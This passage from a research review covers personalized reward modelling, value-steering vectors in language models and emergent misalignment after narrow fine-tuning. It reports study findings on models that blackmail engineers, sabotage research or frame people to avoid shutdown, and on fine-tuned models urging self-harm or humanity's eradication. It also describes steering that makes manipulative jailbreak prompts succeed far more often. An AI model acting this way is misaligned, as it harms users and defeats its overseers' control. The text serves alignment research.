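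| Study | Functions beyond which more helped little | Preferences in the test |
|---|---|---|
| *One Adapts to Any* | 2 | Those of PRISM's participants |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 6 | Language models' judgments, added to PRISM |
| Luo and colleagues | 100 | Qualities such as safety, reasoning and humor |

Shenfeld and colleagues allowed 40 answers per user in this test and describe six functions as a compromise between detail and the amount of data. Each extra function adds a weight the model must estimate from the same few answers. The number of functions may therefore be low only because there were too few answers to estimate more weights, just as a short questionnaire may be unable to distinguish tradition from conformity.

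The fitted functions also have no fixed meaning. Suppose a user's weights are 0.5 on a tradition function and 0.2 on a brevity function. A model could replace the two functions with their sum and their difference, and give the user weights of 0.35 and 0.15. Every prediction would stay the same, so collecting more choices could not show which pair is right. A developer who labels one function "tradition" adds an interpretation that the data don't determine.

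The comparisons also cover much more than values. *P-GenRM* (2026) lists values as just one of the criteria that PRISM's designers provided for judging responses, alongside style, fluency, factuality, safety, diversity and helpfulness. A few functions could therefore predict people's choices without containing any information about their values, as with the wedding toasts that users chose by length and humor.

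Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared direction with directions for 11 concepts to try to identify what it rewards. After they removed the part it had in common with the original reward model, it matched five of them better than chance: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. It did not match the direction for values, but that direction was almost identical to the one for safety, so it was a poor measure of values in particular. The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the example texts. When a different model wrote them, the direction for repetition pointed partly the opposite way.

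People's values can differ considerably even when per-user terms are weak. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a shared model can learn what kind of response suits each kind of request. Someone who asks for help with a baptism probably wants a response that respects religious custom, and a shared model can provide one without knowing who is asking. The per-user terms measure only the differences that the request doesn't reveal. In the opening case, the request about the job reveals little about the user's values, so personal weights could matter more there than in an average conversation.

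To test this, a developer would fit each user's weights on one value domain, such as tradition, and use them to predict choices in another, such as achievement. Most of these studies instead train and test on a random mix of each user's conversations. Kirk and colleagues did include one subject that the 2023 conversations had not covered, emotional wellbeing. The trained models kept their advantage over the generic one on this subject, but most of that advantage came from what the participants had in common.

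## Whether steering one value in a language model moves others

Training a language model to express more regard for tradition may also make it express less interest in novelty, much as opposing values fell in some experiments that tried to change people's values. Models are easier to experiment on than people because a researcher can raise one value, test the model on all the others, undo the change and repeat this with the next value.

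### How a steering vector works

At each layer of a language model, the activations form a list of several thousand numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a researcher adds to these activations to make the model express some trait more strongly. The simplest way to compute one, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of answers to the same question. For example, the question might be whether a couple should marry in their grandparents' church. One answer recommends the church because it honors the family's customs, and the other discusses only the cost. The researcher runs both answers through the model, subtracts the second answer's activations from the first's, and averages the differences over many pairs to get the steering vector.

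If the activations had only three numbers and two pairs gave differences of (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 1), the steering vector would be their average, (2, 0, 0). The first number stays because it was higher for both answers about custom, while the other two, which might reflect length or tone, cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every answer about custom were also more formal than its partner, the vector would make the model more formal as well as more traditional.

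The developer then multiplies the vector by a strength, α, and adds it to the activations while the model runs. A larger α has more effect, up to a point. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model Qwen3.5-9B, it chose answers that expressed the intended value most often when α was about 15 to 20, and less often above that.

The paper compared seven steering methods. Four, including contrastive activation addition, start from differences in activations. The other three search for any vector that makes the model choose the desired answer, whether or not that vector resembles how the model represents the value.

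### Twenty vectors and the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues' study covers Schwartz's 19 narrow values and a twentieth, objectivity. Nearly all of its 26,428 examples came from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labeled with values. Each argument's conclusion became a question, its premise became the answer that expressed the value, and a language model wrote a second answer that didn't. The main experiments used 200 examples per value.

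To compare the vectors with the value circle, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 from each one and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. On an evenly spaced circle of 20 values, neighbors are 18 degrees apart, so their similarity should be 0.95, falling to 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for values ten steps apart. The table shows the rank correlation between the measured and predicted similarities across all 190 pairs.

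| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, computed on sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Activation differences, applied as a rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Activation differences, applied along a curved path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| No steering, activations only | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
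| Three methods optimized on behavior | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that the circle accounts for about 26 percent of the variation in how the pairs rank. Some of the remaining variation is expected, because people's own ratings only roughly fit an evenly spaced circle. But for instruction-tuned models, which developers usually use to build assistants, the best correlation is 0.33, or about 11 percent of the variation.

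With contrastive activation addition, the correlation also rose with model size, from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter model. The correlation can also depend on how researchers set up the comparison, since Abootorabi and colleagues report both 0.37 and 0.50 for this method on Llama-3.1-8B.

Two features of the study may make the circle look clearer than it is. Subtracting the average vector creates some opposition between values, as centering questionnaire scores does, even if the original vectors all pointed roughly the same way. Each argument also supplied nearly three examples on average, each for a different value, so an argument that crowdworkers labeled with two neighboring values could contribute to both vectors and make them more alike.

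Abootorabi and colleagues tested the second possibility by preferring arguments with a single label. The highest correlation in the table fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and the figure for unsteered activations fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Only about half of the examples had a single label, so the test doesn't show how much of the circle would remain without any shared arguments. The 0.51 correlation fell much less, to 0.45 with a new sample of examples and 0.44 with a paraphrased version of the original sample, so the pattern doesn't depend on particular wordings.

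### Side effects on the other nineteen values

Similar vectors don't guarantee similar effects, so Abootorabi and colleagues also steered toward each value in turn and tested the model on the rest. Each test question had two answers, one of which expressed the value being tested. They recorded how much steering changed how often the model chose that answer, and put the results in a 20 × 20 table. The table has 380 side effects, not counting each value's effect on itself.

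Some vectors have larger effects than others, and some values are easier to raise, regardless of their positions on the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of each row and each column to remove both influences. The following invented example shows the method with two vectors and two tested values, with changes in percentage points.

| Steered toward | Conformity | Hedonism | Row average |
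|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +12 | +6 | +9 |
| Stimulation | +4 | +2 | +3 |
| Column average | +8 | +4 | +6 |

Steering toward tradition raised hedonism by 6 points. The average change across all the pairs was also 6 points, but the tradition vector is 3 points stronger than average and hedonism is 2 points harder to raise than average. The expected change is therefore 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 points, which leaves a leftover effect of −1. The other leftover effects are +1 for tradition on conformity, −1 for stimulation on conformity and +1 for stimulation on hedonism. All four have the signs that the circle predicts, although steering raised both values every time. A leftover effect can therefore be negative even when steering raises the opposing value, if it raises it less than expected.

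With the methods based on activation differences, the leftover effects tended to fall with distance around the circle. When Abootorabi and colleagues averaged the effects at each of the ten distances, the rank correlation between closeness and effect ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. For the methods optimized on behavior, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

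Methods whose vectors fitted the circle better also had side effects that fitted it better, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 14 combinations of method and model. But the fit of the side effects correlated nearly as well, at 0.78, with how strongly a method affected its intended value. On Llama, the three methods with the most circular vectors raised the intended value by 18 to 20 points, while those optimized on behavior raised it by only 6 to 8. Stronger steering makes every side effect larger and easier to measure, so strength may explain part of the link on Llama. This is less likely on Qwen, where two of the methods optimized on behavior raised the intended value by about 9 points, close to the 9 to 12 points of the methods based on differences.

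### Two components for ten values

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from a model's own responses instead of prepared answers. They gave models about 26,000 real user queries, both with and without an instruction to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values. Another model judged which responses expressed the value, and the vector was the average activation for those responses minus the average for the rest. Each value had one vector for when the model expressed it spontaneously and another for when it was instructed to. They used a single axis to summarize what the two vectors had in common.

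In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components captured 72.5 percent of the variance among the ten value axes. This is limited evidence that the model represents values in two dimensions, because ten points can differ in at most nine directions, even if each point consists of thousands of numbers. If the ten axes were unrelated, two components would still capture about 22 percent of the variance. The ten values are also broad categories, and axes for hundreds of narrower values might need many more components.

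The values may not form a circle even when two components have a large share. Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the axes to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the fit was 0.29, compared with 0.23 for random directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, both figures were 0.25. The four higher-order values fit better, at 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, but random directions reached 0.56 because four points are easy to match.

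The main components may partly reflect writing style. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for spontaneously expressing the value of power promotes words such as "strategic", "leadership" and "market", while the one for hedonism promotes "delicious", "fun" and "cozy". A contrast between business and leisure writing would separate these two values even if they don't conflict.

Some side effects are unrelated to the circle. When Han and colleagues subtracted each spontaneous vector from the matching instructed one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions. Steering along their average made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded with at least one of nine manipulative prompts from 13 to about 96 percent. The same steering cut the model's accuracy on simple requirements, such as including a keyword or using a certain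 format, from 30 to about 15 percent, so it didn't make the model more obedient in general. A developer who steers an assistant toward tradition with an instructed vector could also make it easier to misuse.

### Steering GPT-4o with a prompt

A developer who can't access a model's activations can describe the desired value in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, did this with GPT-4o for each of the ten values. They measured the effects using responses to real requests for advice and help. An average of 46 people per response had rated how similar it was to their own thoughts, and had also completed Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire. A response counted toward tradition, for example, only if people who valued tradition more tended to agree with it. This method avoids relying on what a text seems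 to express, which can be misleading. When the researchers checked samples from two older datasets in the same way, this test confirmed only 5 percent of the value labels in one and 10 percent in the other.

GPT-4o rated the responses on a six-point scale, and the researchers centered its scores. Steering toward power lowered universalism by 1.10 points and benevolence by 0.86, and raised achievement by 0.49. Power itself rose by 0.55. The full table of results also makes it possible to average the changes by distance around the circle:

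| Steps from the value in the prompt | Average change |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.47 |
| 1 | +0.22 |
| 2 | +0.07 |
| 3 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.23 |
| 5 | −0.18 |

Differences in how strongly each value affects others, or in how easily it can be raised, can't explain this decline, because each of the ten values is steered toward and measured equally often at every distance. The averages therefore support the circle, but individual results often depart from it. The value in the prompt rose more than any other in only four of the ten cases. Steering toward benevolence raised benevolence by 0.11 and security by 1.08, and steering toward security raised its opposite, self-direction, by 0.84.

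Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence well. At least part of the reason for their result is that some values rise more easily than others, whichever value the prompt names. Security rose in seven of the nine cases where the prompt named another value, with an average increase of 0.39 across all nine. Benevolence fell by an average of 0.35 when the prompt named another value. It was one of GPT-4o's highest scores before steering, so it had less room to rise.

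For the values in the opening case, a prompt about tradition lowered GPT-4o's scores for achievement by 0.14 and stimulation by 0.49, and raised universalism by 0.16. It also lowered benevolence by 0.75, although the circle places it next to tradition. An assistant steered this way to suit a traditional user might give less weight to the user's friends and family, which the user is unlikely to want.

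*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) reports that prompting a model to prize one of the 19 narrow values usually raised its scores on neighboring values too. This made the correlations among the model's value scores more like those found in people.

### Links that differ from the theory

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, reached a less favorable conclusion about the match with people. They gave two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, questions about 17 traits and values. They varied the answers by assigning the models invented roles, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, and by amplifying single features of a sparse autoencoder. (This is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.)

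An algorithm then searched for causal links between values in 2,525 sets of answers. It treated two values as linked if they remained related after accounting for the others, and inferred a link's direction where the data allowed. Kang and colleagues used the graph of these links to predict which other values would change when they steered one. They also compared the graph with a reference graph meant to represent human values. The table shows how often values actually changed in tests with new roles and questions.

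| Model and method | Model's own graph: predicted to change | Others | Reference graph: predicted to change | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The models' own graphs were somewhat useful, though about half of the values they predicted would stay the same changed anyway. The reference graph did worse than chance, since the values it predicted would change did so less often than the rest.

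This is weak evidence that the models differ from people, because GPT-4o wrote the reference graph. It was told to use Schwartz's theory and common sense to connect the items on a list that included anxiety disorder, resilience and social cynicism, which are not among Schwartz's values. Schwartz's theory also describes which values are compatible, not which ones cause others. The test counted any change, up or down, so it couldn't show whether opposing values fell.

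The causal links are also uncertain, because a role can change several values directly and the algorithm could mistake this for one value acting on another. In Gemma, assigning a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values on average, while amplifying a feature changed only 4.3. These results show that a developer can predict side effects better from a model's own behavior than from a plausible account of how values ought to be linked. They are compatible with the results of Abootorabi and colleagues, who tested larger models and measured the direction of each effect.

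### Meaning or motivation

Side effects that follow the circle could have a semantic explanation. People often write about custom and obedience together, and contrast both with adventure. A model that has learned these associations would express more conformity and less stimulation when a developer steers it toward tradition, even if it has nothing like a goal. The side effects could also have a motivational explanation, in which values compete to determine what the model does, as Schwartz thinks they do in people.

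Word meanings alone can produce a rough circle. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used models to convert the 57 portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then subtracted the average and compared the 19 values. The similarities between values accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the similarities calculated from people's answers in 49 countries. The models never answered the questionnaire or chose between two acts, so the pattern could not have come from conflicts between goals of their own. Conflicts between the goals of the people who wrote the models' training text may still have shaped it, since those conflicts could be why writers contrast custom with adventure.

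Meaning can also link values that don't share a motive. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good, such as moral and economic value. A steering vector for one could then shift a model's judgments about the other, because people use "good" for both.

The methods optimized on behavior provide further evidence against competition between values. If raising tradition in a model necessarily lowered stimulation, every method that raised tradition should do so. On Qwen, the method with the most circular vectors raised the intended values by 10.0 points. One of the methods optimized on behavior raised them by 9.6 points, but its side effects barely followed the circle. The circular pattern therefore seems to depend on which vector is used rather than which value is raised. But people had written most of the answers that expressed a value, and a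 model had written the alternatives, so optimizing a vector to pick the right answer might have produced one that detects human writing without raising the value at all.

Some results are hard to explain by vocabulary alone. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, spontaneous vectors computed from English text raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points on a six-point scale in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, compared with 1.9 in English. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. So the vectors influence choices as well as words. But a model that imitates a benevolent character would also make these choices, and it could have learned from stories how such characters act.

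To separate the two explanations, a researcher could steer a model toward tradition and then offer it two kinds of choice, worded without naming any values. In the first kind, tradition and novelty compete, as in a choice between the user spending a free weekend at the yearly village festival and spending it on a first trip abroad. In the second kind, tradition is not at stake, as in a choice between trying a new puzzle and repeating an old one. If the values compete, steering should reduce the appeal of novelty only in the first kind of choice. If the vector carries the learned contrast between custom and adventure, steering should also make the new puzzle less appealing. The same test would be harder to interpret in people, because a steering vector takes effect at once, whereas years of conflict between two values may already have lowered one of them in every situation.

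A researcher could also try to predict the 380 side effects that Abootorabi and colleagues measured, first using only how similar the descriptions of two values are in meaning, then adding the correlations among people's ratings to see whether the prediction improves. The most informative pairs would be those for which the two predictors give different results. For example, the correlation between conservation and self-transcendence varies widely between countries, although the questionnaires describe these values in nearly the same words everywhere. If a model's side effects stayed the same when it wrote for users in different countries, they would reflect the descriptions of the values rather than the correlations among people's ratings.

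## Whether training on one value carries over to others

A steering vector works only while a developer is adding it to a model's activations. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, makes a lasting change to the model itself. If a developer fine-tunes an assistant on conversations that favor tradition, its advice about jobs and charities may change too. Most of the evidence on such side effects comes from experiments that trained models to do something bad.

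### Emergent misalignment

The first known case of emergent misalignment came in 2025, when Jan Betley and coworkers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, then asked it about unrelated subjects. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

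Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither caused the effect. The educational version also contained flawed code, so the models seem to have learned something from the code's apparent purpose as well as from its flaws.

Most studies measure the effect with at most a few dozen open-ended questions, often the eight that Betley's team used. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

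The rate of misaligned answers varies greatly with the training data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and asked them the same eight questions. On average, the models gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time after training on bad financial advice and 17 percent after training on flattery, but almost never after training on insecure code.

A rate near zero can still hide a change. Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, using 3,202 test items and excluding any on the subject of the training data. They expressed each increase as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a model that discriminated in 10 percent of its answers before training and 26 percent afterward would score (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.18. Training on insecure code increased discrimination by an average of about 0.18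 on this measure.

Training on bad answers produced an average increase of 0.23 across all the datasets. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on good answers instead, mostly to the same prompts, the average change was −0.02. So the bad answers caused the increase, rather than fine-tuning in general.

Superficial features of the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from response length. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

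### One direction or several

A popular explanation is that the training strengthens a malicious "persona". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how language models learn personas, or types of people, from their training text. If insecure code is the kind of thing a malicious person would write, training on it could strengthen that persona, which would then influence answers on every subject.

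Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and coworkers introduced in 2025, offer a way to test whether training on one value carries over to others. Chen's team computed a steering vector for evil from a model's activations under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and the other telling it to be kind. They also found that narrow fine-tuning could shift a model along such vectors. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers compared a model's internal features before and after harmful training and found "misaligned persona" features that could steer emergent misalignment. A third group extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different harmful datasets and found them nearly the same, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

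Later work suggests more than one direction is involved. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that strengthening any one of several such features can realign a model. But weakening them in the original model often did little to make it misbehave. If a single direction controlled the behavior, both interventions should have worked.

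Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the shared direction depends on the format of the training data. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a model's misalignment direction should make it behave better, so they tried this on the model trained on medical advice:

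| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The one from insecure code | 15.3% |

The direction from insecure code made things worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all misalignment shares a single direction. Format also affected behavior. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

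They also found that misbehavior was worst on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. On average, the correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise used activations recorded before the harmful training to predict which questions would produce bad answers.

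Models that were simply told to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. Their results are good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but a persona could still be involved if training strengthened it mainly in situations like those in the training data.

### A general good–bad dimension

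Different kinds of bad behavior could rise together even if no single internal direction controls misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds, including deception, discrimination, flattery, abusive content and help with weapons of mass destruction. One principal component captured 77.5 percent of the variance in how much these behaviors increased, and all eight contributed to it with the same sign.

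Domingues and colleagues also calculated an effective number of dimensions from the components' eigenvalues, λ:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₈²).

This measure is 8 if all the components are equally large and 1 if a single component captures all the variation. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 for shuffled data.

The analysis may make the behaviors look more closely linked than they are. Before calculating the components, Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average result for each dataset, which removed any tendency of insecure code to increase one behavior and flattery another. Most of the remaining variation was between models trained on the same data. Some models changed much more than others, with an average increase of 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The large first component may therefore partly measure how easily fine-tuning changes a model.

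Models that misbehave at the same overall rate can also do so in different ways. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, the largest gap on any single behavior was typically 0.28, four times what chance would produce. The behavior with the largest gap was often deception.

Still, a general good–bad dimension could plausibly explain why misbehavior spreads. People condemn fraud, cruelty and sabotage in similar terms, so a model could learn to represent them similarly. Training it to do one would then make the others more likely. The "elephant" objection applies here too, because this dimension would rely on everything else the model has learned about what is good.

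A good–bad dimension would reveal little about trade-offs between legitimate values. Suppose a model scores an act as

score = g × goodness + t × tradition + d × self-direction,

where g is 2, t is 0.3 and d is 0.2.

| Act | Goodness | Tradition | Self-direction | Score | Score if g becomes −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to the village festival | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| Taking a first trip abroad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
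| Selling fake festival tickets | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

Reversing g makes the model choose fraud, but it still scores the festival 0.1 higher than the trip because that gap depends only on t and d. A developer could therefore teach a model to avoid every kind of fraud without teaching it whether a particular user would prefer the festival or the trip. The good–bad dimension resembles a person's general level across all values, which also cancels out when two values compete.

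Goodness would not cancel out if the model rated one legitimate value above another. If its training text contained more praise for independence than for custom, the trip might get a goodness of 1.2 and the festival 1.0. Training the model to be good in general would then also favor self-direction. None of the behaviors that Domingues and colleagues measured is a legitimate value, so their results can't show whether this happens.

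### Teaching a model through ethical advice

The effects of training on good behavior can spread as well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a failure in its Claude models. When fictional tests gave the models an unethical way to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down, such as blackmailing an engineer, they sometimes took it. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

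Kutasov and colleagues compared the obvious remedy, training the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, with training it on conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
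| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the tests, although the model itself never had to resist temptation in those conversations. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, while training on cases like the tests brought no improvement there.

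But advice alone was not enough. To produce the conversations, Claude wrote dilemmas based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, then drafted answers and rewrote them to fit the relevant section more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehavior was 19 percent, barely below the original 22 percent, so nearly all the benefit came from the content of the answers. In the comparison with test-like cases, several things also differed at once, including the range of subjects and how carefully Claude revised the text.

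Training on text other than conversations also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse only in situations close to those in the documents, and that the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, documents about aligned AI gave about the same results as documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

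Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that worked best, and their first attempt, which used training cases like the tests, failed in the way Lindsey describes. Their experiments show that broad improvement is possible, but not that a developer can expect it from an ordinary set of good examples.

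### Training on legitimate values

Few experiments train a model on one legitimate value and measure the effect on others. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) comes close. It started with a model that had learned compassion for animals in earlier training and scored 60.2 percent on 30 questions about animal compassion. Training the model to be helpful lowered its score to 35.7 percent. Training it to write code instead resulted in a score of 65.2 percent, not significantly different from the original score.

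Both kinds of training could have made the model forget what it had learned, so forgetting in general doesn't explain the drop. But this doesn't show that helpfulness and compassion conflict, because general conversations resemble questions about animals more than code does, and so may have had more influence on the model's answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train the model on equally general conversations that express compassion or don't involve helpfulness.

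*RobotValues* (2026) trained a small model to choose what a household robot should do when told which human value to put first. The training also made the model better at following instructions to prioritize one of Schwartz's values outside robotics, raising its accuracy on the *Value Portrait* questions from 48.0 to 53.5 percent. This improvement is useful for personalization, but it doesn't show that caring more about one value changed how much weight the model gave another.

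*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes training that targets individual values. It uses 594 descriptions of how people might express Schwartz's ten values, then tests models on new survey questions and on behavior. These tests can show whether a value learned from a questionnaire affects behavior. Testing whether training on tradition affects self-direction would require training ten copies of a model, each on one value, and measuring all ten values in every copy. The results would form a table like the one for steering vectors, which researchers could compare with the value circle.

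### Shared reasons, shared personas and correlated data

If training on tradition did change a model's other values, there are at least three possible explanations.

Training on one value could carry over to another if the same reason supports both. A model that learns to keep customs because older people deserve deference can apply that reason to obeying a grandparent. If it learns to keep customs because they bring lonely neighbors together, the same reason supports visiting a neighbor in the hospital.

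The values could instead belong to the same persona. The model may learn that it is playing a traditional person and take on that person's other likely traits, including ones that don't follow from any reason for keeping customs, such as a taste for old music.

Or the training data could contain both values. If most of the examples about tradition also show people obeying rules, the model learns conformity directly, and nothing has to carry over from one value to the other.

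In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the effect of reasons. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, and the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

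The documents can explain the difference between the two copies, since both were fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. The documents described the model's own values, so the copies might have learned either a reason or a character. The fine-tuning also contributed, because copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed a weaker effect.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared ways of explaining a set of rules about safe behavior. Without explanations, one model misused the rules to justify harmful acts in 20 percent of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules lowered this to 2 percent, and adding more detailed rules lowered it to 12 percent. This is evidence that giving reasons for rules reduces misuse, though more detail about what the rules require can also reduce it somewhat.

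There is also evidence that personas matter. In one test by Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behavior seems to depend on the Claude character. The benefits of ethical reasoning may depend on character too, since an answer that carefully weighs right and wrong also portrays a conscientious speaker.

Correlated data probably explain part of emergent misalignment. The effects of format and similarity to the training examples suggest that models partly learn how to answer a certain kind of prompt, rather than a principle or character that applies everywhere.

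To tell the three apart, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same decisions to attend the village festival, but with different reasons. The reason would be deference to elders in one copy and company for lonely neighbors in the other. If the effect comes from the reasons, the first copy should come to favor conformity and the second benevolence. If it comes from a persona, both copies should become more traditional in unrelated ways, and the change should shrink when they play a character with a different name.

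Two more copies could test whether the effect comes from correlated data. Their training data would mention elders or neighbors just as often, but never as the reason for going to the festival. If these copies changed as much as the first two, the mentions alone would explain the effect.

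## Correlated and opposed values in personalized alignment

A developer who knows how values relate, both among users and inside a model, still has to decide how an assistant should use that knowledge. The decision matters most when users want opposite things, or when one user wants two things that rarely go together.

### Pooling users who disagree

Suppose 60 percent of an assistant's users give tradition a weight of +1 and 40 percent give it −1. They compare wedding toasts that differ by one unit of tradition and in nothing else. By the Bradley–Terry formula, users in the larger group pick the traditional toast 73.1 percent of the time, and those in the smaller group 26.9 percent. Its overall share is

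0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.546.

A single reward model trained on all these choices learns a weight of about +0.19, which reproduces this share but fits neither group. Because the weight is positive, an assistant that picks the highest-scoring toast will give everyone the traditional one, including the 40 percent who would usually reject it. If the groups were the same size, the weight would be 0, and the assistant would choose by length or humor.

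A weight of 0.19 would also result if every user mildly preferred tradition. Distinguishing this from a divided population requires only two comparisons per user, though one is not enough. In the divided population, 61 percent of users would make the same kind of choice both times, compared with 50 percent if everyone had the same mild preference.

Personal weights that can be negative solve the problem once the assistant has seen enough of a user's choices. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a network that infers a new user's weights from comparisons in its input, and proved that it stays biased for some users, however many comparisons it is given. The network averages the user's choices and applies a fixed conversion to the result. In the toast example, a user with a weight of 1 picks the traditional toast 46 percentage points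 more often than the other one, and a user with a weight of 3 picks it 91 points more often. Multiplying these differences, as fractions, by 2.16 gives the right weight for the first user but 1.96 instead of 3 for the second.

Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone are not enough, so they add response times, which carry information about preference strength. But their proof covers a simplified one-layer network, and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to each user separately would recover both weights, given enough comparisons.

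### Side effects on values the user also wants

Suppose an assistant has one control for tradition and one for novelty. Turning either control up by 1 raises that value by 1 and lowers the other by 0.6. If a user wants both values to rise by 1 and sets both controls to 1, each value rises by only 0.4. A developer who has measured the side effect can compensate by setting both controls to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the side effect were 0.9, both controls would have to be set to 10, and steering often stops working well at high strengths.

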